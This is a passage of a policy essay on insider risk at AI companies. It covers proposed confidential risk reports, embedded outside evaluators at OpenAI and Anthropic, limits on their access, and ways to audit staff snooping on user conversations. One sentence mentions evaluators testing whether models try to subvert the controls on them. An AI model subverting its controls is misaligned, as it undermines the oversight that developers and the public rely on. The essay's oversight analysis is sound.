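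*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a report that would give regulators much more detail about insiders. The report would satisfy SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the EU code. In it, a company would explain why neither its models nor its staff could easily use an internal model to cause a disaster. The company would report every three months, and within 14 days if new evidence undermined its earlier argument.

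The section on insiders would include roughly how many people have each level of access and how many can use model versions with weaker safeguards. It would also cover any security breaches, whether the company logs all use of its internal models, and which sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The NSA lacked some of these figures for its own staff.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to send this section to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because it could show a dishonest employee where the gaps are. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which specialists try to break into their systems. The gaps may be large, since Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its protections did not then cover sophisticated insiders.

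The argument for secrecy is good for details such as which alerts nobody reads at weekends, but much weaker for totals. Users would learn a lot from knowing how many staff can open conversations, how many conversations they opened last year, and how many employees the company caught snooping, while a thief would learn almost nothing. The NSA's inspector general released a count of 12 cases with a description of each, and it is hard to see how this helped anyone commit further abuse.

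The value of confidential reports also depends on the regulator who reads them, as Delaney and colleagues accept. If a state office had two people to read four long annexes a year from each company, nobody outside could tell whether it had missed something.

A bigger gap for monitoring is that the proposal explicitly excludes harm that insiders cause without using internal models. It might cover an employee who used an internal agent to search users' chats, if the harm were serious enough, but not one who used the reviewers' ordinary search box. A regulator could fix this by adding the three totals above to the public part of the report.

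### Outside reviewers are insiders too

Every outside reviewer is another person who can see private material. OpenAI's assessors can get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems if their work requires it, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

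Transluce, a research group, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must approve each Transluce assessor and decides what the assessors may see. They will have six weeks with a handful of models and many transcripts from training and testing. They take no payment, and OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their report. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disagreements to the committee.

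Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes six researchers with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove certain material, such as customers' data, which suggests the researchers may see such data.

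Many safety researchers think OpenAI's limits on assessors are too strict. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This restriction may be a serious loss for a study of models, but it also protects thousands of messages that employees wrote without expecting outsiders to read them.

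A different restriction seems harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the company must be involved before any substantive conversation. An engineer who had seen a manager using the monitoring system to search for an ex-partner would be foolish to report it that way. Whistleblower laws might protect the engineer in some cases, but an assessor who could listen in private would be more useful. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

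Payment can compromise an auditor just as a shared boss compromises two approvers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should be able to see.

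The added risk from a few more insiders is probably small. In the earlier example of 200 people with access, the chance of at least one abuse in a year was about 63 percent. Adding 12 reviewers who are as likely as the others to abuse their access raises it to about 65 percent. If the reviewers' presence made everyone about 6 percent less likely to abuse their access, the chance would return to about 63 percent, and if it made everyone 20 percent less likely, the chance would fall to about 57 percent.

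This calculation assumes that all insiders can do equal damage. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a dishonest employee there might learn the weaknesses of two rivals. Evaluators who study attacks also need more dangerous material than people who only check whether staff have been snooping.

An outside auditor could check for snooping with fairly little access. The auditor could start from the audit trail, with codes replacing users' names, and ask the company to match each access to a case. If the company can explain 490 of 500 randomly chosen entries, the auditor would have to open at most ten conversations, and could ask the reviewers who had opened them for their reasons.
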